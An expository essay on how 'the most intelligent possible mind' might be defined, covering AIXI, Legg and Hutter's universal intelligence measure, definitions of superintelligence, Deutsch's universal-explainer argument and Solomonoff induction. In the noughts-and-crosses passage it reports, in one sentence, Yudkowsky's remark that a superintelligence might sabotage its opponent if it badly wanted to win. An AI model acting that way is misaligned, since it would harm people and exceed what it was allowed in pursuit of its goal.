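# Defining a greatest possible mind: formal notions of maximal intelligence

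## What a definition of the greatest mind has to supply

A grandmaster outplays a beginner, an adult reasons better than a small child, and most people would place a dog above a fly. Such rankings raise the question of whether there could be a mind so intelligent that no possible mind surpasses it. Since about 2000, some computer scientists have tried to answer this question with mathematics. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described an idealised decision-maker called AIXI and argued that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

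"The most intelligent possible mind" has the grammar of a description, but so does "the largest whole number", and there is no such number. "The tallest person in this room" works better. The people in the room are the candidates, a tape measure compares any two of them, and a finite group always has a greatest height. Even then the phrase picks out nobody in particular if two people share that height. A definition of the greatest mind has to supply the same four things:

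- a class of candidate minds
- a relation that settles, for any two minds it can compare, whether one is at least as intelligent as the other
- a proof that the class has a top under that relation
- a statement of whether the top is unique

### The candidates

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a computer program. He assumes materialism and reasons that if minds are physical processes, a human or animal mind can be accurately simulated in software. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, so each mind corresponds to a whole number.

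Yampolskiy proves that the class of minds is infinite by starting with a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it with the favourite number changed to N + 1, and repeating this for ever. No mind in this series has to be more intelligent than the one before, so the proof doesn't show that intelligence can increase without limit. If size means program length, an infinite number of minds implies that there is no largest one. Yampolskiy adds that if a mind must have a body to run on, the largest mind may be a design at the physical limits of computation.

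The class could instead contain only the programs that fit on a particular machine, which would make it finite, or every conceivable rule of behaviour, including rules that no program could follow.

### Greatest and maximal

Suppose that Ana and Bela play chess, that Carla and Dov study languages, and that all four sit two tests marked out of ten.

| | Chess | Linguistics |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 |
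| Bela | 6 | 1 |
| Carla | 2 | 8 |
| Dov | 2 | 5 |

The chess marks alone rank everyone, with Carla and Dov tied. An order that ranks every pair, ties allowed, is total. We could instead count one person as at least as able as another only if the first person's marks are at least as high on both tests. Ana would still rank above Bela, and Carla above Dov, but Ana and Carla could not be ranked against each other. An order that leaves some pairs unranked is partial.

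Ana and Carla are each maximal, which means that no member of the class ranks above them. Neither is greatest, because a greatest member has to rank at or above everyone else, and neither does. A maximal member is always greatest in a total order, but in a partial order, proving that no mind ranks above a given one may establish very little. If no two minds in a class were comparable, every one of them would be maximal.

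Adding up the marks gives an overall ranking, but the ranking depends on how the subjects are weighted, and the table doesn't show which weights are right. With equal weights, Ana and Carla tie for first with 10 each. Ana wins 19 to 12 if chess counts double, and Carla wins 18 to 11 if linguistics does.

Theorists of intelligence face the same choice. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argued that intelligence comes in degrees, so a measure that sorts agents is more natural than a yes-or-no test with an arbitrary threshold. He calls AIXI the most intelligent agent with respect to one such measure. AIXI ranks highest because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises that measure. Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent therefore depends on whether the measure captures intelligence, and in 2003 Hutter could offer only his firm belief that it does.

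### Ceilings that no member reaches

Even a total order can lack a greatest member. The numbers below 1 are an example, because for any number x below 1, the number halfway between x and 1 is larger and still below 1. The number 1 is an upper bound, but it does not belong to the class. The whole numbers also lack a greatest member, and they have no upper bound at all. Similarly, if minds are scored on a scale from 0 to 1, their scores might come arbitrarily close to 1 without any mind reaching it, and then every mind would have a superior. This cannot happen in a finite class of minds, because a nonempty finite class under a total order always has a greatest member.

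Whether there is a single greatest mind depends partly on what counts as a different mind. If the candidates are programs, adding an instruction that does nothing to the best one produces another program that behaves identically, so the two tie. If the candidates are ways of behaving, those two programs count as one candidate. Different ways of behaving can still tie, as an example below shows.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

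The relation is the hardest of the four things to supply, because it has to express what intelligence is. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from psychology, collecting ten definitions of human intelligence and looking for what they share. All ten describe an individual dealing with an outside situation. Most also involve some kind of success and a need to learn, since the individual cannot know the situation fully in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments".

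Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, so their definition lists no faculties such as memory or abstract reasoning and can apply to a machine quite unlike a person. They also wanted an absolute measure. An IQ score only compares a person with a group of other people, which is of little use when some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

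One objection is that a mind could be intelligent and want nothing. Legg and Hutter allow this possibility but reply that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a fair reason to leave goalless minds out of a test, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a search for the greatest possible mind, because a mind that can't be observed could still be the greatest.

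The sentence is also too vague to rank most pairs of minds. "A wide range" doesn't specify which environments count or how much weight each one gets, so the problem with Ana and Carla remains.

### Agents and environments

To make the definition exact, Legg and Hutter use a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and reward. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. This goal can cover many tasks because any event can trigger a reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

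Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right but gets nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

The history is the record of everything so far, for instance "guessed one, saw one head, won a dollar; guessed one, saw two heads, won nothing". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function that gives an action for every possible history. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess whichever number has come up most often". A policy has to cover even the histories that never happen. Three guesses and three outcomes make nine possibilities a round, so there are about 3.5 billion possible histories of ten rounds.

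With two fair coins, exactly one lands heads half the time, so always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy does better. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing two earns 81 cents on average. If each lands heads two times in three, guessing one and guessing two are both right with probability 4/9. Infinitely many policies then tie for best, because switching between the two guesses in any pattern earns the same average amount.

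Rewards also arrive at different times, and someone has to decide how much the delay matters. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead, by about 936 to 900.

The standard device for this is discounting. Choose a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives i rounds into the future by γ to the power i. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected result of

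(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) ÷ (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards. The division keeps the value between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten rounds ahead counts for 0.42, and the same reward a hundred rounds ahead for just over 0.004. An agent with this γ looks only about 20 rounds ahead.

The choice of γ can reverse a ranking. When γ is 0.95, the quick agent's value is 0.90 and the explorer's is about 0.21. When γ is 0.999, the explorer has the higher value, 0.94 to 0.90. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition that varied with a free parameter, so they dropped γ and allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The preference between early and late reward remains, but it is now built into the environments.

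Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that a single known environment has a best policy whenever rewards are bounded, there are finitely many possible actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum. There may be several best policies, as the two-in-three coins show.

With more than one environment, there may be no policy that is best in all of them. Hutter's 2003 paper gives an example with two environments. In the first, opening with action 1 brings a reward of 1 for ever after, and opening with action 0 brings nothing for ever after. In the second, the effects are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in therefore risks getting nothing, whichever action it opens with. A policy that opens with 1 and a policy that opens with 0 each do better in one environment, so comparing them environment by environment does not rank them. Weights on the environments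 would produce a ranking, just as weights on the two tests ranked Ana and Carla. But infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would have an infinite sum.

### Programs, complexity and priors

Choosing the weights usually requires some theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite list of rules. A machine that adds one to a row of strokes needs two rules. It moves right if it reads a stroke, and it writes a stroke and stops if it reads a blank. Hutter models the agent and its environment as two such machines, each reading the tape the other writes on.

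A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input, much as a laptop can run any program written for it. Such a machine can be small. Yampolskiy mentions one with four internal states, six symbols and 22 instructions.

A function is computable if some program always finishes and gives the right answer. Addition is computable, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The first program would be wrong in either case. A coin-tossing environment counts as computable because its probabilities can be computed, even though nobody can compute the next toss of a fair coin.

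Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures how simple an object is. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings can't be shortened this way, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

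Changing the reference machine changes K by a limited amount. If the new machine can simulate the old one using a translating program, no object's complexity rises by more than the length of that program. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. K is not computable, so in practice one can only approximate it.

A prior probability is the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for one with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, following the rule 2k, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Since both rules fit the data, a preference for 10 needs another basis, usually Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. A prior of 2 to the power −K, where K is the hypothesis's complexity in bits, expresses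 this preference numerically, since each extra bit halves the probability. If the short rule took 20 bits and the long one 50, the short rule would start out about a billion times more probable, and seeing the four numbers would not change that ratio, because both rules predict them.

Under weights like these, a policy can score well by doing well in the environments that a believer in simplicity would expect, even if it does badly in the one it actually faces. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes one by one, asking "Yes or no?" each time, and hands over the note whenever the player answers yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player answers yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner shoots anyone who answers yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer no and live. Legg and Hutter still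 count yes as the intelligent answer, because the available evidence supports it.

Once the environments have weights, each policy gets a single score, its average value across all of them. Whether there is a best policy again depends on which policies are candidates. AIXI has the highest score of all policies, but Leike and Hutter note that it is not computable and that no computable policy equals its score. They also prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close. A policy can follow a table of AIXI's actions for the first k rounds and act arbitrarily afterwards, with k large enough that discounting shrinks the remaining rewards to almost nothing. (Such a table exists, though the proof gives no method for filling it in.) There is therefore no best computable policy, just as there is no largest number below 1. But if rewards stop counting after a fixed number of rounds, a finite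 table covers every history that matters, and some computable policy achieves the highest score.

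## Superintelligence defined by comparison with humans

Another way to define a very intelligent mind is to compare it with minds that already exist. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

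By this reasoning, more intelligent machines would soon follow the first one to meet Good's definition. Their intelligence might still approach a limit without reaching it, as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approaches 1.

### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence in several ways. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, described one that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The change from "every" to "virtually all" allows a superintelligence to be poor at a few things.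 According to Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Bostrom concedes that another of his wordings, "many very general cognitive domains", is vague.

The 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain that runs a million times faster than a biological one and completes a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (A thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours.)

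A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on work that its members can divide up, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares it with a single sped-up mind on the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel may find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

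Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". This is circular as a definition of greater intelligence. Bostrom explains the idea by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, and the gap between people with and without a particular mental capacity. The guide notes that it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a given factor, whereas ten times the speed has a clear meaning.

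Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence suits different tasks, so the forms differ in what he calls direct reach. He also thinks that each could eventually produce the others, so they have the same indirect reach, which includes whatever they could do with the help of the systems they produce. A speed superintelligence and a quality superintelligence might each be able to do things the other couldn't, in which case neither would rank above the other in direct reach.

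### A policy that people cannot visibly improve

Easy games are a problem for Good's wording. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can far surpass a careful person at the game. If the game counts as an intellectual activity, no machine can be ultraintelligent by his definition.

In *Superintelligent*, an article for the online encyclopaedia Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) avoids this by grading performance in each domain. The top grade is optimal, meaning that doing better is impossible. The next is strongly superhuman, meaning better than all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence has one of these two grades in every cognitive domain. For example, it plays noughts and crosses perfectly but still draws with a careful person, although Yudkowsky adds that it might sabotage its opponent if it badly wanted to win a real game.

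Yudkowsky also gives a criterion for predicting what such a system will do. Let U be its utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the system wants it. Let E[U | π] be the utility that people would expect if the system followed policy π. Suppose someone predicts that the system will follow π₀, but a person can think of another policy, π₁, for which

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]

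The system is then very unlikely to choose π₀, so the prediction is probably wrong. The system may not follow π₁ either, because it may know of something better than both. Similarly, if a friend predicts a top chess program's next move and a chess player sees a clearly better one, the player should doubt the prediction.

The same holds for beliefs. A superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have allowed for their lightness.

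The criterion rules out some policies but doesn't select one. If the best plan people can think of has an expected utility of 10, a system that achieves 11 and one that achieves 11 million both pass. Even a system that only ever matched the best human plan would pass. Yudkowsky's definition also needs the grades because the criterion alone doesn't require the system to be better than people at anything.

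### Ten years of work with 2010 technology

"Better than all humans" could mean better than any individual or better than all of them working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. By comparison, the report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks.

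They make the standard more concrete with a hypothetical contest. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, that existed in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against 30,000 experts, it would have to beat 300,000 person-years of work within a year.

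The definition includes a date because better tools and education keep raising the standard set by human performance. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI of their own and giving it the task, and no system could then count as superhuman. Fixing the technology at 2010 prevents this only if the experts in the contest could not first build an ASI with that technology, and Genewein and colleagues judge that they could not.

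They also considered an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This definition is stricter, perhaps much stricter, because people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might still improve on systems well past the first definition. Genewein and colleagues also thought it could be misunderstood, because even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete. The rest of their report uses the first definition.

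The obsolescence definition comes closer to describing a maximum because adding people to such a system would hardly improve it, though adding another machine might.

### Minimums, and the choice of domains

All these definitions set a minimum level of ability and no maximum. If a machine qualifies as superintelligent, so does one that performs every task a thousand times better, and a third could surpass both. Noughts and crosses has a highest possible standard of play, but a careful child can reach it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to have limits, and compares them to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still burn through a flame-retardant suit. Those limits come from physics and aren't part of his definition. Genewein and colleagues therefore have to take the endpoint of their scale from elsewhere, and they use AIXI.

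The definitions also leave open which domains count. Bostrom's "domains of interest" could mean domains that interest people now, people in a thousand years or the machine. Genewein and colleagues ask which tasks, types of intelligence and humans a definition should use, but treat a detailed answer as outside the scope of their report. They suggest that one could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", which would require forecasting what people will care about.

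Even agreeing on a list of domains wouldn't be enough to rank the machines that qualify as superintelligent, because one might be far better at proving theorems and another far better at persuading people.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes superintelligence as better than humans at any task, and proposes a numerical scale for measuring progress towards it. The scale uses a finite set of tasks, sorted into families, and depends on the choice of tasks, weights and baselines. The tasks yield ten scores, for abilities such as planning and memory. On each score, 0 is usually the performance of a strong existing system, and 1 is a target such as the performance of a team of experts.

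Any result above the target counts as 1. If the expert team completes plans of 80 steps, a machine that manages 80 and a machine that manages 8,000 both score 1 for planning. The scale has a maximum only because every machine that reaches the target gets the same score.

### Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that there is a ceiling on what minds can understand and that people have already reached it. He holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other mind can understand. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, asked him why machines would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. His answer has a part about hardware and a part about software, and runs as follows:

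1. Human brains are Turing-complete, which means that they could run any computer program if they had enough time and memory.
2. Hardware can therefore limit a brain only through its speed and its memory.
3. People can increase both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. There are no concepts that people are inherently incapable of comprehending.
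5. People and AGIs therefore have the same range, and so do people and any extraterrestrials. They differ in speed, in memory and in what they have learned so far.

One objection to the second premise is that love or mathematical insight might depend on a special part of the brain that some minds lack. Deutsch replies that any such part affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, so a person born without the part could use the device instead.

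The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could hold a human intellect if someone altered it neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes mainly lack the right program rather than the computing hardware. Some other mind might then have a program as far beyond a human's as a human's is beyond an ape's. The astronomer Martin Rees holds a similar view. According to Deutsch, Rees thinks that extraterrestrials may comprehend things beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, and that extra hardware would not help.

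Deutsch replies that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable propositions, but he knows of none for incomprehensible concepts. He adds that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, people could still write it down as f(x) and study its properties. This reply puts the burden of proof on Rees, but it doesn't establish the premise. An ape couldn't explain what it was missing, and if some concepts are beyond people, the explanation of why might be beyond them too.

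Another reason Deutsch rejects the comparison with apes is his argument, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, that AI will arrive through a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. On this view, apes and people are not two points on a scale that continues upwards, because nothing has a wider range than a universal explainer. Patel gave the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, which looks like limited creativity. Deutsch answered that the cat is running a sophisticated inherited program, and that creativity begins with things like telling a story. If creativity does come in degrees, the argument for a single jump is much weaker.

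### What can be done in principle and in practice

Bostrom and Deutsch could both be right about quality superintelligence. The guide to Bostrom's book describes it as doing things that humans can't do in practice, whereas Deutsch's claim is about what humans could do in principle. Bostrom's view that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach resembles Deutsch's conclusion. Bostrom and Deutsch differ over how much the practical gap matters. In 2009 Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might be more important than speed and memory.

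The travelling-salesman problem, which Deutsch brings up, shows how large a practical gap can be. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 140 trillion years. A computer a million times faster would still need 140 million years. A better program, which stores the shortest way through each smaller group of cities and builds longer routes from those, needs roughly a trillion steps, which the original computer could finish in about a quarter of an hour.

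Any universal computer with enough memory can run either program, but its owner first has to find the better one. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long, far too many to try one by one. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, even with extra computing power, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Two minds could therefore have the same range in Deutsch's sense, even if one found in an hour what the other wouldn't find in the lifetime of the universe. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success at achieving goals, so under their definition the faster mind would be more intelligent.

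*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, argues against Deutsch that two computers can both be Turing-complete without being equally capable, since one may be far slower or have far less memory. In *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a commenter adds that a universal machine needs infinite memory, which no person has. Finite memory restricts which theories a person can entertain, and the commenter considers this a limit in kind rather than degree.

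Deutsch accepts that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe, and that no computer could simulate the whole universe. He separates limits of time and memory from limits of computational capacity because he thinks the idea of a universal computer makes sense only if they are separate. If memory runs short, he says, more can be added. A commenter who defends Deutsch, alanf, says that the argument doesn't rest on Turing completeness. If people learn how to write AGIs, alanf argues, they will be able to simulate them, and any limit on human understanding would then have to come from something other than memory or speed.

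Deutsch treats finding the program as a matter of learning. Patel asked whether the 21 to 24% of Americans who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except in cases such as brain damage, a difficulty so common must lie in software. He said these people could learn the subject, though they might first have to absorb much of the culture around it. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it.

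Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that people's hardware differs. Deutsch proposed that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child at around age four, and said that neither theory really explains the correlation. His replies are compatible with everyone having the same range, but they don't show that all minds are equally good at finding new programs.

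The third premise raises a different problem. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that a radically augmented person would have a different kind of intelligence, so such a person's abilities tell us little about humans as they are. Genewein and colleagues fixed the technology at 2010 so that people could not borrow the machine's abilities, whereas Deutsch's argument depends on letting them. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to count as human, since a machine can get permanently ahead of people whose technology is fixed, but may never do so if people can use any technology they eventually build.

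If Deutsch is right, an enormous number of minds, including those of almost every living person, tie for the top of a ranking by range. A ranking by speed or memory would separate them, and whether it has a top depends on physical limits.

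## The best possible predictor: Solomonoff induction

A predictor receives a sequence of bits (0s and 1s) one at a time and, before each one, gives the probability that it will be a 1. It takes no actions and collects no rewards, so it is a simpler kind of mind than Legg and Hutter's agents. Its task is still broad, because bits can encode text, pictures and measurements. In 1964, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff set out to describe a predictor that, given enough data, is "at least as good as any other that may be proposed" (Sterkenburg, 2018, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*).

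### Building the predictor

Solomonoff's method, now called Solomonoff induction, treats every program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Take every program that prints bits on a chosen reference machine.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is its length in bits.
3. Whenever a new bit arrives, delete the programs that printed a different one.
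4. To predict the next bit, add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the total weight of all the remaining programs.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. For a particular five-bit program, that chance is 1/32. No complete program in the machine's language is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1.

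Suppose that there were only four programs.

| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111111… (only 1s) | 2 bits | 16/64 |
| B | 101010… (repeats 10) | 3 bits | 8/64 |
| C | 110110… (repeats 110) | 5 bits | 2/64 |
| D | 110111… (only 1s after the 0) | 6 bits | 1/64 |

If the true sequence is the output of C, the predictions go as follows.

| Bits seen so far | Programs left | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
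|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 19/27 | 1 |
| 11 | A, C, D | 16/19 | 0 |
| 110 | C, D | 1 | 1 |
| 1101 | C, D | 1 | 1 |
| 11011 | C, D | 1/3 | 0 |

The worst prediction is for the third bit, when A still has most of the weight. By the sixth bit only C and D remain, and C's continuation is twice as probable as D's because C is one bit shorter. After that only C is left, and every later prediction is certain and correct.

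Hypotheses can also be probabilistic. A program might compute a probability for the next bit instead of printing the bit itself. A fair-coin program, for example, would always output 1/2. No data can refute that program outright, so instead of deleting it, we multiply its weight by the probability it assigned to the bit that arrived. If the fair-coin program were four bits long, it would start with twice the weight of C. After the twelve bits 110110110110, its weight would have shrunk by a factor of 4,096 while C's stayed the same, putting C ahead by 2,048 to 1.

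### Dominance and the limit on errors

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) measures a predictor's errors by logarithmic loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that arrived, its loss for that round is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 3 bits when p is 1/8.

In the example, the six losses are 0, 0.51, 2.66, 0, 0 and 0.58, or about 3.75 bits in total. The same total comes from multiplying the six probabilities together:

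1 × 19/27 × 3/19 × 1 × 1 × 2/3 = 2/27

This is C's share of the starting weight, and −log₂(2/27) is about 3.75. The predictor incurs no further loss on this sequence, so its total loss depends only on the true program's starting weight.

The general result has a short proof. Let P(x) be the probability that a hypothesis gives to a whole sequence x, and let w be the weight of that hypothesis. The predictor is a mixture of all the hypotheses, so the probability it gives to x is

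M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term:

M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

This property is called dominance. The mixture may give a sequence a lower probability than some hypothesis does, but never lower by more than the constant factor w, however long the sequence is. Taking logarithms turns the factor into a sum:

loss of M on x ≤ loss of P on x + log₂(1/w)

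If the hypothesis has complexity K, then w is at least 2 to the power −K, and the extra loss is at most K bits.

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the starting weight could be as low as one part in about 10³⁰, yet the predictor's total extra loss never exceeds 100 bits. (Sterkenburg's 2018 paper uses natural logarithms, so the same limit becomes 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3.) If the source is deterministic, the predictor can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less in at most 100 rounds, because each such round adds at least 1 bit to its loss. It can give the correct bit a probability below 0.9 in at most 657 rounds. If the source is random, even someone who knew it exactly would lose something in most rounds, and the predictor's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that person's. Over a million rounds, the difference averages no more than 0.0001 bits a round.

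The limit also applies to the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Sterkenburg measures this gap in each round by taking the difference between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities of a 0, doing the same for a 1, and adding the squares of the two differences. For the 100-bit source, the expected sum of these gaps over all rounds is at most 69.3. The sum can be finite only if the gaps shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1.

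The theorem limits the total loss but not when it happens, so a long run of correct predictions does not show that the last error has passed. For example, a source might print a million 0s and then only 1s. Its program is short, because "a million" takes few bits to write. But the program that prints only 0s is even shorter, so the predictor will be almost certain of another 0 when the first 1 arrives.

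### What the reference machine changes

The programs' lengths, and therefore their weights, depend on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter a sequence's complexity. If the limit for two particular machines is 200 bits, whatever the sequence, the difference is negligible for a sequence of a million bits, at most 0.0002 bits per symbol. For a sequence of six bits, it could be about 33 bits per symbol, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about sequences that short.

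Suppose that on another machine D is two bits long and C is six. After 11011, D has sixteen times the weight of C, and the predictor assigns a probability of 16/17 to the next bit being 1. On the original machine that probability was 1/3. The data so far fit both programs equally well, so they give no reason to prefer either machine.

Sterkenburg notes that if two machines are fixed before the sequence grows, the complexities per symbol they assign to it converge. But once a sequence is fixed, machines chosen afterwards can assign it complexities that differ by any amount. If the source is computable, two Solomonoff predictors with different machines will both converge on the truth with probability 1, but for any two such predictors there are other sequences on which their predictions never converge. The choice of machine can do more lasting harm to an agent than to a predictor, because an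 agent's actions affect which data it sees.

Solomonoff's weights are often said to justify Occam's razor, because they favour short programs and the resulting predictor provably works. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because the proof relies on dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. Larger weights do give stronger guarantees, but since the weights add up to at most 1, at most 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses can have a limit of 100 bits or less, and the choice of machine determines which ones.

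### Ranking predictors

Dominance suggests ranking one predictor at least as high as another if its total loss never exceeds the other's by more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the sequence. This order is partial, because some predictors can't be compared. For example, if one predictor always gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1, each falls further and further behind the other on some sequences. A mixture, however, ranks at or above every predictor in it. Solomonoff predictors built on different machines tie, so if one of them is greatest, it isn't the only one.

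Calling Solomonoff's predictor the best because it converges on the truth assumes that a computable process generates the data. The statistician Schervish, whom Sterkenburg quotes, joked that statisticians have to use computable methods but that, as far as he knew, natural processes did not have to be computable.

The alternative is to treat the hypotheses as competing predictors. The dominance proof holds for every sequence, including those that no program could generate, so the mixture predicts about as well as any predictor in it without any assumption about nature. It may do badly on an uncomputable sequence, but only if every predictor in it does badly too. Sterkenburg compares this with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does.

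This second claim is the one that matters for defining a greatest mind, because it compares minds with other minds. Proving it requires that the rivals include every possible predictor and that the mixture itself be a possible predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a "cleverest possible" learning machine cannot exist. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define by logic how strongly a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam held that an adequate definition must eventually detect any computable pattern and must itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

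No computable predictor can detect every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by calculating, before each bit, the probability the predictor assigns to a 1. The next bit is 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that comes next. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so it is a pattern the predictor should have detected.

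Laplace's rule, a classic method of prediction, is an example. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is 0. The result is the easily predicted sequence 101010…, on which Laplace's rule loses at least 1 bit every round while program B loses nothing.

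Mixing Laplace's rule with program B, with a weight of 1/2 on each, fixes this failure. By dominance, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most 1 bit on any sequence, and on 101010… its total loss is at most 1 bit. The mixture therefore ranks strictly above Laplace's rule. But it is also computable, so the same construction yields a new sequence that it predicts badly, and the same repair yields a better predictor. Every computable predictor has a superior in this ranking, so the class of computable predictors has no maximal member and hence no greatest one.

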